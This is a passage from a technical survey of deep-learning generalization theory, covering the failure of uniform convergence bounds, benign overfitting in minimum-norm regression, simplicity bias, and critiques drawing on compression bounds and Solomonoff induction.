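The result does depend on the training settings, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge:

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, batch size 1 | $m^{-0.43}$ | $m^{0.68}$ |
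| Batch size 32 | $m^{-0.44}$ | $m^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $m^{-0.35}$ | $m^{-0.07}$ |

With larger batches or a shallower network, the bounds do shrink, but more slowly than the error. In a separate experiment with 16,384 training examples, smaller batches raised the bounds by a factor of about 100 while slightly lowering the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the noisier updates of small batches move the weights further from where they started.

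These measurements are evidence against bounds based on particular norms. A better description of the functions SGD reaches might still work, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how tight a bound the best possible description could give.

### The smallest possible class

Choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of typical datasets, which must contain a random training sample with probability at least $1-\delta$. Run the learning algorithm on every dataset in $\mathcal S$, and keep only the functions it returns. A class any smaller could miss the function that training produces. Write $h_T$ for the function learned from dataset $T$, $e(h)$ for the test error of $h$, and $\hat e_S(h)$ for its error on dataset $S$. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is then

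$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}=\min_{\mathcal S}\ \sup_{S,\,T\in\mathcal S}\ \big|\,e(h_T)-\hat e_S(h_T)\,\big|.$$

$S$ and $T$ can be different datasets, because uniform convergence requires every function in the class to have a small gap on every typical dataset, including those the function was not trained on.

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. It also has a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, each an independent Gaussian with variance $32/D$, so $\|x_2\|^2$ is about 32. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each of the $m$ training examples. The signal weights become $w_1=2mu$, which points in the right direction. The noise weights become $w_2=\sum_i y^{(i)}x_2^{(i)}$, the sum of the training noise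 vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The prediction is correct when the label times the output is positive. That product is

$$y\,h(x)=y\,w_1\!\cdot x_1+y\,w_2\!\cdot x_2 = 4+y\,w_2\!\cdot x_2 .$$

On a training point, the noise overlaps with its own copy inside $w_2$ and adds about 32 to the signal of 4, for a total near 36. On a new point, the noise is independent of $w_2$ and adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With a thousand noise dimensions per training example, the standard deviation is about 1, so the signal outweighs the noise on all but about 4 in 100,000 new points.

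Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label. Each example's overlap with its own copy changes from $+32$ to $-32$, and the product becomes about $4-32=-28$. The other examples' noise shifts this by only about 1, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong, even though its error on new data is nearly zero.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is exactly as probable as the original, and we have no more reason to exclude it from $\mathcal S$. We may discard datasets with a total probability of $\delta$, but we must discard the same ones for every function in the class. To avoid keeping any dataset together with its altered partner, we would have to discard half of the total probability. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for $\delta\le1/4$ and large enough $D$, every allowed $\mathcal S$ contains some dataset and its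 partner such that the classifier trained on the first generalizes well but misclassifies every example in the second. If the generalization gap is at most $\epsilon$, the tightest bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$.

### Two spheres and a conjecture

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Nagarajan and Kolter used data without separate noise coordinates. The points lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point was on, using $m$ training points, with $m$ between 4,096 and 65,536. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$.

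This time they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. Since the points are spread uniformly over both spheres, the altered dataset is again as probable as the original. The network misclassified every point in it. Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Near a random test point, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres, but around a training point it bulged far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side.

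This part of the evidence is experimental and sensitive to the setup. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the altered dataset perfectly, so the argument no longer worked. The argument is also weaker when the training set is too large for the network. Extending the method to photographs would require a way to alter images that produces equally probable ones, which is much harder to find than a reflection or a change of radius.

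Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD in overparameterized networks finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities around the training data. The large-scale simplicity would explain why the networks generalize. In their linear example, $w_1$ corresponds to the simple part and $w_2$ to the irregularities. The conjecture would also explain why theorists had obtained better bounds for compressed or noisy networks. Compression and noise may remove the irregularities, leaving a simpler function to which uniform convergence applies.

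### Does the failure matter?

The theorem covers only training without explicit regularization, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with regularizers such as weight decay. The restriction is modest, since Zhang and colleagues had found that networks generalize without explicit regularization.

The restriction to two-sided bounds is more serious. In the linear example, the gap is large because a function with almost no test error does badly on a dataset it was not trained on. Machine learning users worry about the reverse, low training error with high test error. If we drop the absolute value and bound only $e(h)-\hat e_S(h)$, the problem disappears, because this difference can't exceed $e(h)$, which is tiny for every function in a suitably chosen class.

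Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call the two-sided failure "not a particularly concerning failure mode". They point out that whenever an algorithm generalizes, some class containing its typical outputs has a good one-sided bound, so an argument like Nagarajan and Kolter's can never rule out one-sided bounds. But to identify that class in this way, we must already know that the algorithm generalizes, so the existence of the class doesn't explain why it does. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of the objection, noting that the standard proof techniques control the absolute difference and are difficult to make truly one-sided.

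They also argued that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples. These bounds are usually stated as one-sided, but the underlying theorem limits a divergence between training and test error that is large when either greatly exceeds the other. Their proof covers bounds that are first derived for a stochastic network and then transferred to a single network. With one common method of transfer, any such bound for the linear example is at least about $e^{-3/2}$, or 22%, even as the true error approaches zero. This is a much weaker result than the main theorem, where the bound is nearly 100%. The proof also does not apply to Dziugaite and Roy's bounds, which are for the stochastic network itself.

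### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that the learned function may belong to no class with a good two-sided bound. They proposed applying uniform convergence to a surrogate $Q$ for the learned predictor $\hat h$, and accounting separately for the differences between them:

$$\mathbb E[e(\hat h)-\hat e(\hat h)]=\mathbb E[e(\hat h)-e(Q)]+\mathbb E[e(Q)-\hat e(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat e(Q)-\hat e(\hat h)].$$

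Only the middle term, the surrogate's generalization gap, needs uniform convergence. The first term is how much the learned predictor's test error exceeds the surrogate's, and the last is how much the surrogate's training error exceeds the learned predictor's.

For the linear classifier above, we can take $Q$ to be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has few weights and makes no errors, so the last two terms are easy to control. The first term is the harm the noise weights do on new data, which we still have to calculate from the Gaussian distribution. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that uniform convergence provides only part of the explanation. The surrogate bounds of 2026 deal with the same difficulty by measuring disagreement on unlabelled images.

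Negrea and colleagues mainly apply their approach to linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had established conditions for "benign overfitting", in which this solution fits noisy labels perfectly and its loss on new data still approaches the best possible value. Negrea and colleagues proved that uniform convergence fails for the solution itself. They used the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels as a surrogate, which can't be computed in practice but can be used in a proof. They first claimed slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett and colleagues, but adopted the same conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error.

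### Counting only perfect fits

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro also studied minimum-norm regression, with a few useful features and very many "junk" features unrelated to the label. They first confirmed the negative result. When there are no useful features, the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If we reverse the sign of every junk feature and train on the altered data, the resulting predictor outputs $-y$ on each original example. Its squared loss on those examples is $(-y-y)^2=4y^2$, or $4\sigma^2$ on average, while its loss on new data is about $\sigma^2$. The two-sided gap is therefore at least $3\sigma^2$, however we choose the class.

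Zhou and colleagues then restricted the class to predictors that have a small norm and fit the training sample exactly. This excludes the predictor that caused the trouble, which has a loss of $4\sigma^2$ on the sample. The restricted class depends on the sample, but this kind of guarantee has a precedent in Leslie Valiant's founding work on learnability in 1984. They proved that if we allow norms up to $\alpha$ times the minimum, the worst loss among the exact fits approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A solution whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a loss at most 21% above the optimum. In their setting, a small norm and a perfect fit are enough together but not separately.

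Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every weight vector of norm at most $B$ that fits the $m$ examples exactly has a loss on new data of at most about

$$\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{m},$$

up to a factor that approaches 1. Under conditions for benign overfitting, and when the norm of the true weights contributes little, the smallest norm that achieves an exact fit is about $\sigma\sqrt{m/\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives $\sigma^2$, the lowest loss anyone could achieve. The constant matters a great deal here. An earlier theorem of the same form had an upper limit of $200{,}000\,\log^3 m$ where this one has 1, and even a factor of 2 would have left a bound of twice the optimal loss.

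So uniform convergence can explain at least one case of successful overfitting. Bartlett and Long had shown that no tight bound on excess loss can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues' bound avoids this limit by also using the fact that the training error is zero. A follow-up, *Optimistic Rates* (2021), extended the guarantee to predictors that don't fit the training data perfectly.

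These results are still far from covering neural networks. The proof by Koehler and colleagues relies on Gaussian inputs, and they left other distributions open. Squared loss can also be a poor guide to classification accuracy. Suppose we divide Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier by 36, so that its outputs on the training points are close to the labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Its outputs on new points are only about $\pm0.11$. Nearly all have the right sign, but the squared loss is about 0.79, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Even a perfect bound on that loss would not show that the classifier is almost always right.

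### When no bound of any kind can be tight

Besides the limit discussed earlier on estimates made from the training set and the trained function, Gastpar and colleagues proved a result for estimates that use a complete description of the learning algorithm. It is much broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem because it covers every way of estimating test error from the training sample, one-sided or not. But it applies only to estimates that must be accurate across many data distributions, while Nagarajan and Kolter showed that one technique, uniform convergence, fails even when we know the distribution.

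The proof uses the fact that an overparameterized learner can't succeed on every problem. Suppose it is biased towards some set of functions and learns them well. A small sample from a function outside this set can look just like a sample from a function inside it. The learner fits both samples perfectly but succeeds on only one of the problems, and the data can't show which problem it faces.

Gastpar and colleagues worked this out for linear functions in arithmetic modulo a prime $q$, where any two different functions agree on exactly $1/q$ of the inputs. With $q=11$, a learned function is therefore either perfect or wrong on 91% of inputs. They proved that no estimate can be reliably accurate on all such problems when the learner has a suitable bias and fewer examples than input coordinates. In a suitable mix of these problems, every estimate is off from the true error by at least 0.45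 in more than 40% of cases, so none does much better than a coin toss between "perfect" and "91% wrong".

Such functions look nothing like photographs, although some specially designed networks can learn the two-label version with SGD. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of their results to published bounds is debatable. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterized models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. Their later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), connects the problem to stability. It shows that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss is stable enough, but not for those whose inductive bias makes them unstable in certain ways.

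## Does a preference for simple solutions resolve the puzzle?

A learner that can fit anything must have an inductive bias, something that leads it to select one function over others that fit the data equally well. Many theorists now believe that neural networks generalize because they tend to learn simple functions. To turn this into an explanation, theorists have to define "simple" and show why simple functions should do better on new data, and the second task has proved much harder than the first.

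### The smallest solution of a linear model

Zhang and colleagues ended their 2016 paper with a case in which the bias can be calculated. The case is a linear model with $m$ examples and at least as many features, where $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ is the vector of labels. If there are more features than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors $w$ satisfy $Xw=y$.

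Each SGD step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always have the form $w=X^\top\alpha$. A perfect fit then requires $XX^\top\alpha=y$, which has exactly one solution. Any other perfect fit is $w+v$ with $Xv=0$. Since $v$ is perpendicular to every input, it is also perpendicular to $w$, and

$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

SGD therefore finds the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, even though the loss doesn't penalize large norms. Flatness can't explain why it finds this one, because the curvature of the squared loss is the same at every solution.

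The inputs enter the equation for $\alpha$ only through their dot products. Replacing these with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, amounts to fitting a linear model with many more features. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues solved the equation in under three minutes and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel applied to raw pixels had an error of 46%, slightly better than the perceptrons. When they passed the images through 32,000 random convolutional filters first, the error fell to 17%, not far from the small Inception network's 14.25%. None of these models used regularization. Adding it lowered the 17% error to 15% but didn't help on MNIST.

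Within one set of features, the norm separates good solutions from bad ones. A model forced to fit random labels on the test images as well has a much larger norm. But a smaller norm doesn't always mean a smaller error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images with wavelets, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that the minimum norm was "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

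That comparison is a slightly unfair test of the norm, because the two models use different features, and multiplying every feature by ten divides the norm by ten. This dependence on the features is also a problem for the explanation, because the norm ranks functions only after someone has chosen the features, and on CIFAR-10 that choice accounted for most of the improvement.

### When fitting noise does no harm

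A simplified case shows how the benign overfitting studied by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler works. Suppose the data has $k$ useful features, each with variance 1, and $D$ junk features, which are unrelated to the label and have total variance $\lambda$. The labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

If $D$ is much larger than $m$, the junk parts $z_i$ of the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has a squared length of about $\lambda$. The minimum-norm solution can then fit the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in each label with junk weights of roughly $\sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i/\lambda$, whose squared norm is $m\sigma^2/\lambda$. On a new example each junk feature has a variance of only $\lambda/D$, so these weights add

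$$\frac{\lambda}{D}\cdot\frac{m\sigma^2}{\lambda}=\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{D}$$

to the expected loss. Estimating the useful weights adds about $\sigma^2k/m$, as in ordinary regression. (The total junk variance $\lambda$ must also be small compared with $m$, or the solution will use junk to fit the signal too.) With 10 useful features, 1,000 examples and a million junk features, the loss is about 1.1% above the best possible.

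The learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise, much as Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured for neural networks.

Now suppose that the label depends on the million weak features. A thousand examples determine only a thousand of the million directions, so the minimum-norm solution recovers about 0.1% of the signal. The algorithm still fits the data perfectly and returns the smallest solution, but a preference for small solutions no longer suits the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that Ohad Shamir argued more generally in 2022 that benign overfitting on one learning problem rules it out on others.

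### Does the preference come from gradient descent?

For deep networks, nobody has a formula for the solution that SGD finds. SGD may steer towards good solutions, or good solutions may outnumber bad ones among the weight settings that fit the data, an idea called the volume hypothesis. Researchers can test this hypothesis with "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a draw fits the training set.

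Chiang and colleagues tried guess and check in 2022 and found that the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check produced networks that generalized worse than those trained by gradient descent, most clearly when the networks were wide.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They studied a simplified task, reconstructing a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. (In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row.) Their model is a product of $d$ weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them.

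As the width $k$ grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent Gaussian variables, so the measurements carry no information about the rest of the matrix. Increasing the depth $d$ has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, and if the true matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess and check generalizes badly falls as $1/d$.

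In experiments with a rank-one 5-by-5 matrix and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at every width when the model was linear or used the tanh function. Together with an earlier guarantee for gradient descent, the width theorem proves that some overparameterized models need gradient descent to generalize. The width theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, and the depth theorem covers only linear networks. The depth result also depends on the model suiting the task, since a preference for rank one would presumably hurt if the true matrix had full rank.

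### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The argument starts from what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, meaning a mild preference for some solutions over others in a model that can represent almost anything.

Wilson's main example is a degree-150 polynomial fitted with a penalty of $\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$ on its coefficients. Because the penalty doubles with each power of $x$, the polynomial uses high powers only when the data require them. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a kernel method that predates modern deep learning, to repeat the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fits every training label,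 and its test error rises steadily as more labels are altered.

Wilson treats double descent the same way. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. A linear model has only one perfect fit at that threshold, and the norm of that fit may be very large. Each extra feature adds more perfect fits, so the smallest norm among them cannot rise. Physicists had described double descent by 1989.

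These examples show convincingly that the puzzle isn't specific to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues had already drawn that conclusion from their kernel models, and remarked that the source of generalization is not easy to understand even for linear models. The behaviour is easier to study in a simpler model, but finding it there doesn't explain why the preference suits the data.

Wilson favors the volume hypothesis as the explanation for where the preference comes from. Larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training, and Wilson suggests that flat, compressible solutions fill a growing share of the space of weights as networks get larger. An optimizer would then have to be "actively adversarial" to miss them. The width theorem is a counterexample to the general claim, because guess and check is not adversarial and still fails. However, the theorem does not settle whether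 the claim holds for practical image networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger compression bias.

Wilson also makes an exception for representation learning, networks' ability to learn their own features, and says it is not entirely clear why they do this so efficiently. Because the choice of features mattered so much for the kernel models, this exception covers a large part of what makes networks generalize well on images.

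### Simple functions and small classes

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" has changed meaning. In the classical theorems it describes a class of functions, and a simple class is one with little capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The newer accounts apply it to a single function that has a small norm, a smooth graph or a short description.

Simplicity in one sense does not imply simplicity in the other. A small class of only complicated functions gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of straight lines. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single adjustable number, but together they form a class of infinite VC dimension.

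Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a short textbook proof to make the same point. Take any class $H$ and add one fixed function $f$, however wild, to all its members. For the random signs $\sigma_i$ in the definition of Rademacher complexity,

$$\sup_{h\in H}\sum_i\sigma_i\big(h(x_i)+f(x_i)\big)=\sup_{h\in H}\sum_i\sigma_i h(x_i)+\sum_i\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

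The last term averages to zero, so the complexity stays the same. The classical theory gives better guarantees for smaller classes, whichever functions they contain.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the new explanations have a gap. The classical norm to prefer simple classes rests on a theorem that holds for every data distribution. But the claim that SGD generalizes because it tends to find simple functions also requires the assumption that simple functions suit the task. Calling this tendency "Occam's razor" makes the assumption look like an established principle.

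### Does the countable-class bound close the gap?

Wilson answers with the bound for countable classes, whose penalty depends on the probability $P(h)$ assigned to the learned function before seeing the data. If short descriptions get high probabilities, this bound seems to be the missing theorem, because it links the simplicity of a single function to its test error.

However, the proof requires only that $P$ be fixed in advance. The theorem would still hold if we shuffled the probabilities among the functions, so even a function that looks very complicated could have a probability of one half. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the bound is essentially a form of structural risk minimization, an older method that divides a large class of functions into smaller classes and penalizes functions from the more complex classes. At most $2^\ell$ functions can have descriptions of $\ell$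 bits or fewer, so a short description matters because it places the function in a small class.

Wilson argues that description length depends little on the choice of programming language. A compiler can translate one language into another, so lengths in the two differ by at most the length of the compiler. That is typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. The argument is a good one for large language models but not for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, 4.5 kilobytes of description add 50 percentage points to the bound on test error, so the compiler alone could make the bound too loose to be useful.

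Even so, the bound closes more of the gap than Sterkenburg and colleagues' conclusion suggests. If we choose an ordinary programming language in advance and then find that a trained network fits its data and has a short description in that language, the theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the network's test error is low. We only have to assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, not that the world is simple.

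The bound doesn't explain why a function with a short description fits photographs with their true labels, or why training finds such a function. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point in reply to the compression bounds, which are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible. For an explanation, Lotfi and colleagues themselves appealed to the structure of real datasets.

Noisy labels expose another limit. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random. Any function that fits them all must encode which ones are flipped, and this takes about 0.47 bits per example in any code chosen beforehand. The penalty is then at least

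$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47\ln 2}{2}}\approx 0.40,$$

or 40 percentage points, and it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The sharper PAC-Bayes inequality still allows an error of about 28%, while the best possible predictor is wrong only 10% of the time. These bounds therefore can't show that a model which fits noisy labels perfectly is close to optimal, which is what the theory of benign overfitting proves for linear regression. Wilson's claim that they cover benign overfitting holds only in a weaker sense, for models that can fit noise but generalize well on structured data.

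### A bias from outside the data

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no amount of data can supply the missing assumption. They start from a No Free Lunch theorem, which they prove by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and we have seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that agree with these observations, and for each possible value at 0, exactly $19^{15}$ of them take that value.

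Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$, which gives 0 at $x=0$. But $f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, in arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the data, and it gives 9 at that point. Choosing a small class doesn't determine which function to prefer, because each belongs to a class of 361 functions. The linear functions include $f_1$, and the functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$ include $f_2$. Uniform convergence gives both classes the same guarantee.

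Experience alone can't justify favouring functions like $f_1$, because we can treat each past problem as one example in a larger learning problem, where the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. If a population of creatures starts with functions drawn uniformly at random, those that survive three tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Guess and check with very wide random matrices has much the same problem, since the examples it has observed carry no information about the rest.

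Ebtekar and colleagues propose Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, as a starting bias. It predicts by averaging over all computer programs, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. The average therefore assigns any data at least about $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the program assigns it. Under the logarithmic loss used for language models, this means the program's total loss can be at most about $\ell$ bits lower than the average's. Over a million predictions, a 1,000-bit program can do better by only about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

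To avoid an arbitrary choice of programming language, they let every program use all the information the observer already has. A long program then counts as short if the observer can download it with a short command. Their main theorem states that, up to a constant, a rival method can beat this one only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the observer lacks.

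This justifies the bias without assuming that the world is simple, but it guarantees only that no method available to the observer would do much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. The theorem also applies only to logarithmic loss. If we count mistakes instead, some sequences make the method wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. Finally, no computer can run the method exactly.

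To explain why neural networks generalize, we would also need to show that they behave like this ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that they do as preliminary. For example, Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that wide networks with random weights are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not equivalent to them, and the effect on practical training is unknown.

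Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the more modest approach of explaining the match between bias and data one domain at a time. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argued in 2025 that photographs have particular statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found the same year that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for image classification but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

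Following Goldblum and colleagues, Wilson argues that neural networks and many kinds of real data share a bias towards short descriptions. Wilson reports that even convolutional networks, which were built for images, have a bias that provably helps on tabular data. The proof is a nonvacuous generalization bound, which shows only that the network does better than guessing, so another method may still do much better on the same tables.
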